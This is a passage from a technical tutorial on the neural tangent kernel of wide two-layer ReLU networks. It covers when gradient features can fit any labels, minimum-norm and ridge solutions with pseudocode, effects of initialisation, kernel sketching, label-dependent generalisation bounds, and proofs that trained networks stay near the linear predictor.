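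A network of width m samples this space at m random points. To turn θ into weights for the finite feature map, Ji and Telgarsky give unit r the vector a_r·θ(w_r)/√m. The signs a_r cancel again, and the finite prediction is the average of θ(w_r)·x over all m units, with inactive units counting as zero.

They apply this to classification with targets of +1 and −1. Suppose θ(v) never has length above 1 and gives every training input a prediction of the correct sign and of size at least γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the finite-width predictions then have the correct sign and a size of at least γ − √(2·ln(n/δ)/m) on all training inputs. For 1,000 inputs, 10,000 units and δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is at most 0.045. The required width depends on n only through a logarithm and γ, because the bound concerns a single predictor chosen before drawing the weights, whereas the Gram matrix has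 to be accurate for all predictors at once. For random labels, though, γ can be as small as order 1/√n, and the required width then grows roughly in proportion to n.

### When the features can fit any labels

A linear predictor can match every possible list of n targets if and only if the n columns of Z are linearly independent, or equivalently, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is positive. In the example, the eigenvalues are about 0.81 and 0.44, so some choice of weights fits the targets 1 and 0 exactly.

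The n feature vectors can be linearly independent only if md ≥ n, but this condition is not sufficient. For example, suppose we train the four-unit network on three inputs at angles between 26.6° and 90°, where the activation pattern is always (1, 1, 1, 0). On that cone, φ is a linear function of a two-dimensional input, so the three feature vectors are linearly dependent even though each has eight entries.

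Parallel inputs can prevent an exact fit at any width. The inputs x and 2x have the same gates, so φ(2x) = 2φ(x). Every prediction on 2x is therefore twice the prediction on x, and no predictor can give both inputs the value 1. Du and colleagues prove that parallel inputs are the only obstacle at infinite width, where λ0 > 0 if no two training inputs are parallel.

To see why, suppose that some combination of the feature functions, Σ_i c_i·φ_{x_i}(v), is zero for almost every v. Each training input x_i defines a hyperplane v·x_i = 0 in the space of weight vectors. Because no two inputs are parallel, some point on this hyperplane lies on none of the others. Moving v across the hyperplane at that point flips only the gate for x_i and changes the sum by c_i·x_i. The sum is zero on both sides, so c_i must be zero. This holds for every input, so the feature functions are linearly independent.

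Opposite inputs also count as parallel here. The two feature functions of a single pair x and −x are orthogonal, so one such pair causes no problem. But φ_x(v) − φ_{−x}(v) equals x for almost every v, and any d + 1 vectors in R^d are linearly dependent, so d + 1 such pairs always have linearly dependent features. Adding trainable biases removes both problems because it appends a 1 to every input, and two vectors that both end in 1 are parallel only if they are equal.

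For finite width, Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, show that when the inputs are random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the features can fit any targets with high probability if md exceeds n by a factor of some power of log(md). This is nearly the condition that counting features gives, md ≥ n. Their theorem excludes sample sizes close to d², d³ and higher powers of d. In simulations with ReLU features and d = 20, the smallest eigenvalue became positive abruptly at md ≈ n, apparently without the logarithmic factor, and the training error vanished at the same point.

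They also calculate the smallest eigenvalue. For inputs of length 1 with inner product t, we can write the limiting kernel as

K∞ = t/4 + t·arcsin(t)/(2π) = t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + …

On the diagonal, t = 1 and the terms after t/4 add up to ¼. Away from the diagonal, random inputs have t of order 1/√d, so these terms are of order 1/d. The Gram matrix is therefore close to a quarter of the sum of the input inner-product matrix and the identity matrix. If n > d, the inner-product matrix is singular, so the Gram matrix's smallest eigenvalue is about 0.25. Montanari and Zhong prove this for n well below d². For n between d² and d³, with some margin, their formula gives ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09.

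A two-layer ReLU network with 2m units can represent any of these linear predictors. Montanari and Zhong replace each hidden unit with a pair whose weight vectors are w_r plus and minus the fitted weights scaled by a small factor. They subtract the two activations and divide by that factor. The result is exact on the training inputs if the factor is too small to flip a gate, apart from a factor of 2 that can be absorbed into the output weights. A network can therefore fit any n targets with about 2n/d hidden units, up to logarithmic factors. However, the construction requires very large output weights, and it does not show that gradient descent would find such a solution.

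The rank of Z also matters away from the starting weights. If the loss is differentiable at a point, its gradient Z(u − y) is zero there, and the columns of Z are linearly independent, then u = y and the training error is zero. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Soudry and Carmon that every differentiable local minimum has zero training error if md ≥ n. They add that gradient descent might instead approach a point where an input lies on some unit's activation boundary and the loss is not differentiable.

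### Similar inputs and the condition number

A positive λ0 can still be tiny. Two nearly identical inputs have nearly identical features, and fitting different targets on them takes large weights. For two inputs of length 1 at a small angle θ, the limiting 2×2 Gram matrix has the smallest eigenvalue

½ − cos θ·(π − θ)/(2π) ≈ θ/(2π).

For two inputs at an angle of 1°, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0029. Adding more training inputs can lower the smallest eigenvalue but cannot raise it, so one such pair keeps λ0 below 0.0029 for the whole data set. Scanning for near-duplicates is therefore a quick first check before relying on any guarantee that involves λ0.

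Without gates, the smallest eigenvalue would be even smaller. For the matrix of inner products between the raw inputs, it is 1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2, or about 0.00015 at 1°. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is about 13,100 for the raw inputs and 350 for the ReLU features. Gradient descent generally takes longer when this number is large.

The gates help because a few hyperplanes pass between the two inputs, and the corresponding units are active on only one of them. This increases the angle between the feature vectors from 1° to about 6.1°. A random hyperplane separates inputs 1° apart with probability 1/180. With 100 hidden units, there is a 57% chance that no hyperplane separates them, in which case the angle between the feature vectors is still 1°. The gates therefore help with close pairs only if the network is wide enough.

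Liu and Hui (2023), in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization*, prove the general result for infinitely wide two-layer networks in which only the hidden weights train. On any data set, the ReLU kernel has a larger smallest eigenvalue and a smaller condition number than the matrix of input inner products, when both are scaled to the same diagonal. They also study training all layers. In that case, a network with one hidden layer increases the angle less, by about 4.4° instead of 6.1° for the pair above, because output-layer features barely separate similar inputs. Each additional layer increases the angle again.

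Liu and Hui's experiments used networks with 512 units per layer on five data sets: synthetic Gaussian points, three image collections and speech recordings. At the random starting weights, ReLU networks had larger minimum angles and smaller condition numbers than networks without activation functions, and the condition number fell steadily as depth increased from 1 to 10 hidden layers. The comparison with linear networks is somewhat one-sided because the synthetic set has 2,000 points in five dimensions, so the matrix of input inner products is singular and its exact condition number is infinite. Deeper networks also trained faster on the three data sets where they measured this, as expected from better conditioning, but depth changes much about training besides the condition number.

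### The spectrum when only the output layer trains

Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks*, describe almost the whole spectrum of the Fisher information matrix for a related model. They train only the output layer, so their model uses the output-layer features instead of the gradient features in Z. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely data determine each combination of weights. For a linear predictor with noise of variance 1, it is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the inputs. In the infinite-width limit, its eigenvalues are those of the kernel, for the same reason that ZZᵀ and ZᵀZ have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

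For standard normal inputs, three groups of eigenvalues make up more than 97% of the total when d is large. With d = 100, there is one eigenvalue of about 16, then 100 of 0.25 and 5,049 of about 0.0016. Even across these groups, the largest eigenvalue is about 10,000 times the smallest. Takeuchi and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed to estimate a combination of weights accurately is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue.

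These numbers do not apply to hidden-layer training, but we can compare the two kernels term by term. For inputs of length 1, the output-layer kernel is 1/(2π) + t/4 + t²/(4π) plus higher powers of t. Both kernels equal ½ at t = 1. Of that ½, the powers above t² contribute about 0.011 in the output-layer kernel and 0.09 in the hidden-layer kernel. For random inputs with n between d² and d³, these higher powers determine the smallest eigenvalue, which is therefore about eight times larger with gradient features than with output-layer features.

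## Fitting the linear predictor

With the gates frozen, fitting the linearised network is ordinary linear regression. The starting weights already produce some output on every input, so the fit only has to supply the difference between the targets and those outputs:

1. Draw the starting weights W0 and the signs a_r, and keep both.
2. Compute the gate of every unit on every training input.
3. Form the feature matrix Z or the Gram matrix K = ZᵀZ.
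4. Subtract the starting outputs u(0) from the targets y to get the residuals e = y − u(0).
5. Solve (K + λI)α = e for the coefficients α, where λ ≥ 0 is an optional penalty.
6. On a new input z, predict f(z; W0) + Σ_i α_i K(x_i, z).

In the following pseudocode, the rows of X are the training inputs, the rows of W0 are the starting vectors, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry:

```
G     = (X W0ᵀ > 0)                  # n × m gates, 0 or 1
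u0    = max(0, X W0ᵀ) a / √m         # starting outputs
K     = (X Xᵀ) ∘ (G Gᵀ) / m
alpha = solve(K + λI, y − u0)

G_new = (X_new W0ᵀ > 0)              # gates still come from W0
k_new = (X_new Xᵀ) ∘ (G_new Gᵀ) / m
f_new = max(0, X_new W0ᵀ) a / √m + k_new alpha
```

The code never forms the md features. To recover the fitted weights, add (a_r/√m) · Σ_i α_i G_ir x_i to each starting vector w_r.

### The minimum-norm solution

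Let b = W − W0 be the change in weights, written as one vector of md numbers. An exact fit requires Zᵀb = e, which is n equations in md unknowns. If md is larger than n, there are usually infinitely many solutions.

To find the shortest one, split b into a combination of the columns of Z and a remainder c perpendicular to all of them, so that b = Zα + c. The remainder has no effect on the training predictions, because Zᵀc = 0, but it adds |c|² to the squared length of b. The shortest solution therefore has c = 0. Substituting b = Zα into the equations gives Kα = e, so if K is invertible,

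b = ZK⁻¹e, with squared length eᵀK⁻¹e.

In the four-unit example, the starting outputs are 0.4 and 0.7 and the targets are 1 and 0, so the residuals are (0.6, −0.7). Solving with the Gram matrix, whose rows are (0.75, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.5), gives the coefficients α ≈ (1.120, −1.714). The new weights are

| Unit | Starting weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1.336, 0.448) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.850, 1.237) |
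| 3 | (−1, 2) | (−0.150, 1.763) |
| 4 | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |

On the test input z, the starting output is 0.14 and the kernel values are 0.4 and −0.088, so the prediction is 0.14 + 1.120·0.4 + 1.714·0.088 ≈ 0.739.

Gradient descent on the linearised network finds this solution even though the loss does not penalise the length of the change. In gradient flow (the limit of infinitely small steps) on half the sum of squared errors, the weights move with velocity Z(y − u), where u is the current list of training outputs. This velocity is always a combination of the columns of Z, so W − W0 never has a perpendicular part c. If the training error reaches zero, the change must therefore be the shortest one that fits. Arora and colleagues obtain the same result for finite steps by summing them as a geometric series, which converges if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of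 K. This bound is about 2.46 in the example.

"Shortest" here means closest to W0, so a different starting point generally leads to a different predictor. This description also assumes that all weights have the same learning rate. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that with unequal rates, gradient flow minimises a weighted distance in which movement counts less for weights with higher rates.

### How the predictions change over time

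The training outputs change at the rate Zᵀ times the velocity of the weights, which gives du/dt = K(y − u). Since K is constant, the solution is

u(t) = y − exp(−Kt)(y − u(0)).

The matrix exponential acts separately on each eigenvector of K. The component of the residuals along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i shrinks as exp(−λ_i t), so components along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues shrink faster. An eigenvalue is large when, for the pattern of errors given by its eigenvector, the training inputs push the weights in similar directions. A small change in the weights then corrects many errors at once.

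In the example, the eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue (0.81) is (0.91, 0.41), which moves both outputs in the same direction. The eigenvector for the smaller eigenvalue (0.44) is (0.41, −0.91), which moves them apart. Because the two inputs have a positive kernel value, training moves the outputs together faster than it separates them. But this task mainly requires separation, since the residuals have a component of 0.26 along the first eigenvector and 0.88 along the second. At t = 5, less than 2% of the first component remains, compared with 11% of the second, and the outputs are 0.955 and 0.089.

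The difference in speed can be much larger. For two inputs 1° apart, the infinite-width eigenvalues are about 0.997 and 0.0029. Gradient flow removes 99% of an error that both inputs share by t ≈ 4.6, but takes until t ≈ 1,600 to remove 99% of a difference between their errors.

Ge and Lu (2025), in *Neural Tangent Kernels for Complex Genetic Risk Prediction*, give a simpler formula that multiplies the whole correction by 1 − exp(−ηt), where η is the learning rate. This would be right only if all the eigenvalues were equal. The final solution is the same, but the formula omits the order in which components are learned, and therefore the effect of early stopping.

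### Ridge regression and early stopping

With noisy targets, an exact fit may be undesirable. Ridge regression minimises |e − Zᵀb|² + λ|b|², which penalises large changes in the weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives λb = Z(e − Zᵀb), so b is again a combination Zα of the columns of Z. The coefficients satisfy λα = e − Kα, which rearranges to the system in step 5:

α = (K + λI)⁻¹e.

As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm one. With λ = 0.1, the outputs in the four-unit example are 0.907 on x, 0.138 on x', and 0.635 on z.

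Ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(λ_i + λ) of the residual along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i, and gradient flow stopped at time t leaves a fraction exp(−λ_i t). If λ = 1/t, both methods fit most of each component whose eigenvalue is well above λ and almost none of each component whose eigenvalue is well below it, but early stopping fits the components with large eigenvalues more completely.

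One can choose λ or t by testing several values on held-out data. After a single eigendecomposition of K, which takes on the order of n³ operations, trying many values of either requires little extra computation. Ge and Lu, for example, compute a kernel from the initial gradients of networks with at least 1,000 hidden units and choose λ between 10⁻³ and 10² by cross-validation. They also point out that the method is equivalent to a standard model in genetics, in which λ is the ratio of noise variance to genetic variance.

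### The starting output and paired initialisation

We can separate the effect of the starting output by rewriting the minimum-norm prediction. If k(z) is the list of kernel values between z and the training inputs, the prediction is

k(z)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f(z; W0) − k(z)ᵀK⁻¹u(0)].

The first term is the kernel regression prediction when the starting function is zero. The bracket is the error in predicting the starting function at z from its values on the training inputs. In the example, the first term is 0.597 and the bracket is 0.141. The bracket does not depend on the targets, and it varies from one random draw of the weights to the next.

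*A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) shows that, on average over random starts, this part adds to the expected squared test error. Its remedy, paired initialisation, duplicates each hidden unit with the opposite output sign, so each pair cancels and the network starts at exactly zero on every input. The kernel stays the same because it does not depend on the output signs. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) uses this construction with fixed output signs, drawing half of the hidden vectors at random and copying them to the other half.

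The two members of a pair receive opposite gradients, so they separate as soon as training starts. But pairing leaves a network of width m with only m/2 independent gates, so its kernel fluctuates as much as that of an unpaired network of width m/2.

Another option is to multiply the starting weights by a small factor κ. This shrinks the starting output by the same factor, but it also lets smaller weight changes flip gates, a problem that pairing avoids. Because gates flip more easily, the width required in Arora and colleagues' theorems grows as 1/κ².

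*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) argues that random initialization can greatly increase error in high dimensions. They study wide ReLU networks with all layers trained and show that starting from a nonzero function has the same effect as subtracting that function from the target. The starting function is rough relative to the kernel, so it is hard to learn from samples, however smooth the true target is. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the expected squared error with n samples falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)).

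With d = 10, halving the error at this rate takes about 20 times as much data. When the network's output starts at zero, their upper bound for targets in the kernel's own function space shows that the error falls at least as fast as n^(−11/21). At that rate, halving the error takes about 3.8 times as much data. The error also fell faster with paired initialisation in experiments on artificial data with 5 and 10 dimensions.

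Chen and colleagues recommend pairing, but they also treat the result as evidence against the theory. Ordinary networks start from a nonzero output and still perform well on high-dimensional data, which would be hard to explain if they behaved like this kernel method.

### Random gates or the infinite-width kernel

To approximate a particular network, we need that network's own gates and initial output. For prediction alone, the infinite-width kernel is often better because it removes the random error in K. We normally use it with an initial output of zero.

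Arora and colleagues, in their paper on infinitely wide networks, compared random gradient features with the exact kernel on photographs of aeroplanes and cars. For a convolutional network of depth 3, gradient features from random networks with 128 channels gave 87.25% accuracy, and the exact kernel gave 92.15%. With an additional pooling layer and depth 11, the gradient features gave 56.55% and the exact kernel 95.40%. These kernels are much more complicated than a two-layer network's, so the gaps do not carry over directly, but they show how much accuracy can be lost by using a finite sample of gradients.

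Even in the small example, the choices change the prediction at z considerably:

| Method | Output on x | Output on x' | Output on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm from W0 | 1 | 0 | 0.739 |
| Gradient flow from W0, stopped at t = 5 | 0.955 | 0.089 | 0.682 |
| Ridge from W0, λ = 0.1 | 0.907 | 0.138 | 0.635 |
| Minimum norm, paired initialisation | 1 | 0 | 0.597 |
| Minimum norm, infinite-width kernel, zero start | 1 | 0 | 0.677 |

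### Explicit features, kernels and sketches

Fitting with explicit features means solving an md × md linear system, while the kernel gives an n × n system, so the kernel is the natural choice when md exceeds n. With 10,000 inputs of dimension 784 and 10,000 hidden units, the features take up 314 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers and the Gram matrix 0.4 gigabytes.

Ge and Lu state that building the kernel takes n²P operations for a network with P parameters, and solving the system takes another n³. For hidden-layer features, the pseudocode above builds the kernel in about n²(m + d) operations instead of n²md, which is about 700 times fewer for the sizes just mentioned.

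For large n, the n² memory and n³ solving time become prohibitive. Han, Avron and colleagues (2021) address this in *Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel* with a shorter feature map. They rejected raw gradient features because finite width introduces error and the vectors are too long. By their count, a network with 16 hidden units has 127,040 gradient features on MNIST, which matches 12,704 weights for each of ten outputs. Most of the random error comes from having too few gates, but each additional random gate adds d features.

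Han and colleagues compress these features by sketching. Apart from signs and scale, the gradient features are the md products of one of the m gates and one of the d input coordinates. A basic sketch assigns each entry of a long vector to one of s bins at random, gives it a random sign, and adds up the entries in each bin. On average, the inner product of two such sketches equals the inner product of the original vectors. To avoid forming the md products, Han and colleagues sketch the gates and the input separately, then combine the two sketches by a circular convolution, which a fast Fourier transform computes in about s·log s operations. The result is a sketch of all the products, and one can choose its length s independently of the number of gates.

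With n training examples and s features, fitting takes time of order ns² + s³ instead of n³. In the worst-case bounds, the number of features needed for a kernel error of ε grows as ε⁻⁴ for sketched features and ε⁻⁸ for raw gradients, ignoring logarithmic factors. These bounds cover deep networks with all layers trained and are pessimistic for the hidden-layer features of a two-layer network, where on the order of ε⁻² gates are enough. An experiment on 10,000 MNIST images gives more convincing evidence against raw gradients, which had the largest kernel error of the three methods tested at equal feature length.

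On four regression data sets, they used 10,000 sketched features:

| Data set | Training inputs | Exact kernel: error, seconds | Sketched features: error, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperConduct | 19,077 | 513.25, 51.9 | 527.58, 7.9 |
| Protein | 39,617 | 90.03, 243 | 90.28, 13.9 |
| WorkLoads | 179,585 | out of memory | 24,300, 50.9 |
| MillionSongs | 467,315 | out of memory | 80.77, 149.7 |

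The sketch was up to 17 times faster, with little loss of accuracy. On 90 small classification data sets, average accuracy was 81.84% with sketched features and 82.24% with the exact kernel. The exact kernel is therefore simple and practical for small data sets, and sketching is worthwhile once n reaches the tens of thousands.

### A generalisation bound that depends on the labels

In 2019, researchers were trying to explain why networks that can fit random labels nevertheless generalise well from true ones, and why they train more slowly on random labels. Arora and colleagues offered an answer to both questions using the infinite-width Gram matrix H^∞. For a wide two-layer ReLU network with a small starting output, trained to convergence, they proved that the expected test loss is at most about

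√(2·yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y / n),

plus a term of order √(log(n/(λ0δ))/n), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The result assumes inputs of length 1 and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction. It also bounds the classification error for labels of +1 and −1.

The main term follows from the minimum-norm solution, which moves the weights a distance B = √(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y) from a zero start. The linear predictors with weight changes of length at most B have Rademacher complexity at most B/√(2n), because each input's feature vector has squared length about ½. This complexity measures how well the predictors can match random signs on the training inputs. A standard theorem bounds the gap between test and training loss by twice the complexity, which is √2·B/√n.

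The bound depends on the labels through yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y, where the component of y along each eigenvector of H^∞ contributes its square divided by the eigenvalue. For two inputs 1° apart, labels of 1 and 1 contribute about 2, but labels of 1 and −1 contribute about 700. For random labels, the average of this quantity is at least 2n, so the bound is typically around 2 or more and guarantees nothing, as expected, since no method can predict random labels. For a linear target with a coefficient vector of length 1, the quantity is at most 9 at any sample size, so with 10,000 inputs the main term of the bound is at most 0.042.

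Arora and colleagues tested these ideas on two classes of MNIST and two classes of CIFAR, with 10,000 training images from each dataset. Their networks had 10,000 hidden units and κ = 0.01. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors, and training was faster on the true labels. Training was extremely slow on labels chosen to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the main term of the bound rose along with the test error.

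The experiment supports this quantity as an indicator of difficulty, but the theorem does not cover the experiment. *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* (2020) adds an error term to the bound proportional to √n·κ/(λ0δ), which vanishes only if κ shrinks faster than λ0/√n. With 10,000 images and κ = 0.01, √n·κ is 1, and dividing by λ0δ makes the term larger.

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019) later extended the approach to networks of depth L. It proves a bound of order L·√(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n), where Θ is the Gram matrix of the deep network's kernel, and describes this bound as tighter than the earlier one. A review, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), groups both with bounds based on how far the weights move from their starting values. It notes that the two-layer measure increases with label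 corruption on MNIST and CIFAR, and the deep version on MNIST. All of these quantities treat the kernel as fixed, so they describe a trained network only to the extent that its features don't change during training.

### Common errors

The starting output is easy to handle inconsistently. In the example, solving for the full targets instead of the residuals and then adding the change to W0 gives training outputs of 1.4 and 0.7 instead of 1 and 0. Solving for the residuals but omitting the starting output from the prediction gives 0.6 and −0.7. When λ = 0, comparing the training predictions with the targets reveals both errors. It does not reveal the error of treating the starting output as zero in both the fit and the prediction, which fits the targets exactly but gives 0.597 at z instead of 0.739.

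Another common mistake is recomputing the gates from the fitted weights, which often happens when code passes those weights to the network's ordinary forward function. The gates of units 2 and 3 then change on z, and the result is 0.679, which is the network's output at the fitted weights, not the linear prediction. Recomputing the gates during the fit also changes K, so the minimum-norm and ridge formulas no longer apply.

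Scaling conventions differ between papers. Han and colleagues multiply the activations by √2, which doubles the hidden-layer kernel. When λ = 0, a factor common to K and k(z) cancels, but a factor in only one of them rescales the whole correction. With a ridge penalty, doubling the kernel has the same effect as halving λ. Misiakiewicz and Montanari divide the squared error by n, so for 1,000 inputs a penalty of 0.001 in their convention corresponds to λ = 1 here.

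A nearly singular Gram matrix can produce large coefficients without an error message. For two inputs 1° apart, a difference of 0.1 between their residuals gives coefficients of about ±18. Solving in 64-bit arithmetic reduces rounding error but not sensitivity to noise in the targets. Reducing that sensitivity requires a positive λ or early stopping.

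## Proving that a trained network stays close to the linear predictor

With the minimum-norm weights from the four-unit example, the linearised network outputs 0.739 at the test input z, and the ReLU network outputs 0.679. A proof that training a wide network amounts to linear regression has to bound this gap and show that gradient descent takes the ReLU network to nearly the same weights as the linearised one. Both parts rely on counting activation flips. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) call this method "coupling" and find it in most of the early papers that train only the hidden layer.

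### An exact formula for the error

Let g_r be unit r's gate on an input x at the current weights, and g_r(0) its gate at the starting weights. Both models use the current w_r, so subtracting their outputs gives

f(x; W) − ⟨φ(x), W⟩ = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r (g_r − g_r(0)) (w_r·x).

A unit whose gate has not changed contributes nothing. If the gate has opened, g_r − g_r(0) is 1 and w_r·x is positive. If the gate has closed, g_r − g_r(0) is −1 and w_r·x is negative or zero. The product is |w_r·x| either way, so

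f(x; W) − ⟨φ(x), W⟩ = (1/√m) Σ a_r |w_r·x|, summed over the units that have flipped on x.

This holds for all weights, however far they are from the start. On an input with no flips, the two models agree exactly.

In the four-unit example, two units flip at z:

| Unit | w_r·z at the start | w_r·z after fitting | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.408 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.470 | −0.235 |
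| 3 | −0.4 | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.060, which is the difference between 0.679 and 0.739.

No gate flips on x or x' at these weights, so the ReLU network outputs exactly 1 and 0 on the training inputs. No gate flips on them earlier in the gradient flow either, so the two models have the same loss gradient throughout and follow the same path. Gradient flow on the ReLU network therefore ends at exactly these weights. The two models' disagreement at z comes entirely from gates that flip on z.

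For smooth activations, proofs usually bound the error with Taylor's theorem instead. The second derivative of the output with respect to w_r is (a_r/√m)·σ''(w_r·x)·xxᵀ, and the mixed derivatives between different units are zero. If the input has length 1 and all the weights together have moved a distance B, the error is at most B²·max|σ''|/(2√m). This bound does not apply to ReLU networks, because Taylor's theorem requires a gradient that changes continuously, and the ReLU's gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. Using the formula anyway would give an error of zero, since the ReLU network's second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

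### From small movements to small errors

Suppose that x has length 1 and no weight vector has moved further than C/√m. Each pre-activation has changed by at most C/√m, so a unit can have flipped only if its pre-activation started within C/√m of zero. The probability of this is at most 0.8C/√m for a standard normal pre-activation, so at most 0.8C√m of the m units flip on average.

A flipped unit has crossed zero, so its current pre-activation is also at most C/√m in size. Inserting both bounds into the exact formula gives an average error of at most

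(1/√m) · 0.8C√m · C/√m = 0.8C²/√m.

With C = 1 and 10,000 units, up to 80 units flip and the error is at most 0.008, while with a million units, up to 800 flip and the error is at most 0.0008. As the width grows, more units flip, but they make up a smaller share of the network and their total effect shrinks. The bound also doesn't account for the signs a_r. In the example, the two flipped units have opposite signs, so their effects mostly cancel. The bound is therefore probably loose for many inputs.

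The result is much weaker if we know only the total movement B and not how evenly it is spread over the units. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* handles this case with a threshold r. Up to constants, at most rm units start within r of their boundary, and at most B²/r² units can move further than r. Setting r = (B²/m)^(1/3) balances the two counts, so about (Bm)^(2/3) units can flip. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error by a constant times B^(4/3)/m^(1/6). Halving this bound takes 64 times the width, compared with 4 times when each unit's movement is bounded separately.

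### Why each weight vector moves so little

The convergence proof of Du and colleagues supplies the missing bound on each unit's movement. It assumes inputs of length 1, targets of bounded size and λ0 > 0. As in the linear model, the training outputs under gradient flow satisfy

du/dt = K(t)(y − u),

but the Gram matrix K(t) now uses the gates at time t. If its smallest eigenvalue stays well above zero, the error shrinks exponentially. The proof shows that this keeps the weights near their starting values, which in turn keeps K(t) near K(0).

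We first assume that no weight vector has moved further than a distance R. A gate can then have flipped only if |w_r(0)·x| < R, which has probability at most 2R/√(2π). This condition includes every unit that some movement of length at most R could flip, so the bound applies to the trained weights even though they depend on the random initialization.

An entry of K(t) changes only through units that have flipped on one of its two inputs, so its average change is at most 4R/√(2π). Adding up all n² entries and applying Markov's inequality, Du and colleagues find that with probability at least 1 − δ, no eigenvalue shifts by more than

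4n²R/(√(2π)·δ).

Setting R to a small constant times δλ0/n² makes the shift at most λ0/4. If the network is wide enough, all eigenvalues start above ¾λ0, so they stay above ½λ0.

The squared error now decays at a guaranteed rate, because its derivative is −2(y − u)ᵀK(t)(y − u) ≤ −λ0‖y − u‖². Therefore

‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ exp(−λ0t)·‖y − u(0)‖².

The speed of each weight vector is at most √(n/m)·‖y − u(t)‖, since each training input contributes a push of at most |y_i − u_i|/√m. The errors decay exponentially, so the total distance is finite even if training never stops. Du and colleagues give it as

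√n·‖y − u(0)‖/(√m·λ0).

Their calculation contains a small mistake. The squared error decays as exp(−λ0t), so the error decays as exp(−λ0t/2), and the bound on the distance should be twice as large. The corrected bound, called R' below, increases the required width by a factor of 4 but does not change its order.

The bound on the movement assumes a stable Gram matrix, and the stability of the Gram matrix assumes a bound on the movement. If R' < R, a proof by contradiction shows that both hold throughout training. If some weight vector did move a distance R, there would be a first moment at which this happened. Up to that moment, all movements would be at most R, so the Gram matrix would be stable and the movement would be at most R', which contradicts a movement of R because R' < R.

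The same bounds let us compare the two models after each has been trained separately. Let Δ be the difference between their training outputs, and suppose that K(t) never differs from K(0) by more than ε in any direction. Subtracting the two equations of motion gives

dΔ/dt = −K(0)Δ + (K(t) − K(0))(y − u).

The first term shrinks the difference, and the second adds to it at a rate of at most ε‖y − u‖, which decays. Solving this shows that ‖Δ‖ never exceeds about 0.6·ε‖y − u(0)‖/λ0. Integrating the corresponding equation at a test input gives a bound also proportional to the changes in the kernel. For fixed training data, these changes are of order 1/√m, so the difference between the trained network and the trained linear model on any fixed input shrinks at that rate as m grows.

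Gradient descent with finite steps complicates the proof because a unit can flip during a step. Du and colleagues separate the units that cannot flip from those that might, and treat the second group's contribution as a perturbation. Their theorem requires a step size of order λ0/n². For n = 100 and λ0 = 0.1, that is 0.00001, ignoring constants, and halving the squared error at the guaranteed rate takes about 1.4 million steps. On the same data, gradient descent on the linear model in the infinite-width limit would be stable for step sizes up to at least 0.04.

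### How wide the network has to be

The condition R' < R requires a width of order n⁵‖y − u(0)‖²/(λ0⁴δ²). The squared starting error is of order n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, so Du and colleagues arrive at

m of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

For 100 training inputs and λ0 = δ = 0.1, this is 10¹⁹ hidden units, ignoring constant factors. Including those factors raises it to about 2 × 10²¹ for targets between −1 and 1.

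Much of the required width comes from the choice of inequalities. Du and colleagues deliberately used the simplest ones and expected sharper ones to lower the width. If we replace Markov's inequality with Hoeffding's, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of units within R of their boundary is at most 0.8R + √(ln(n/δ)/(2m)) on every training input at once. Each entry of the Gram matrix changes by at most about 1.6R, and each eigenvalue by at most 1.6nR. The allowed movement R rises from order δλ0/n² to order λ0/n. If we also use paired initialisation, which removes the random starting output, the required width falls to order n⁴/λ0⁴, or 10¹² in the same example, ignoring constants.

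That is still far from any practical network. The bound on the movement assumes that all training inputs push a unit in the same direction for as long as the slowest component of the error persists. In the example with 100 inputs, a starting error of length 10 gives C = 2√n·‖y − u(0)‖/λ0 = 2,000. The error bound 0.8C²/√m then falls below 0.01 only when the network has about 10¹⁷ units.

Later work has proved convergence under much weaker conditions. Li and colleagues cite a result that requires the square root of the number of weights to exceed the number of training inputs, n, so 100 inputs require more than 10,000 weights. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that a width of order log n is enough for gradient flow to reach a global minimum with high probability, if the inputs are high-dimensional and only weakly correlated.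 However, a narrow network can fit the data by changing its gates, so a width that guarantees convergence may be too small to keep the network close to the linear predictor.

### Classification and the margin

The proof for the squared error controls all eigenvalues of the Gram matrix because the targets could lie in any direction. For classification with labels of +1 and −1, one predictor that gets every sign right is enough. Ji and Telgarsky use this to show that the required width can grow only logarithmically with n. They train with the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·f)), which approaches zero as the output f grows in magnitude with the same sign as the label y.

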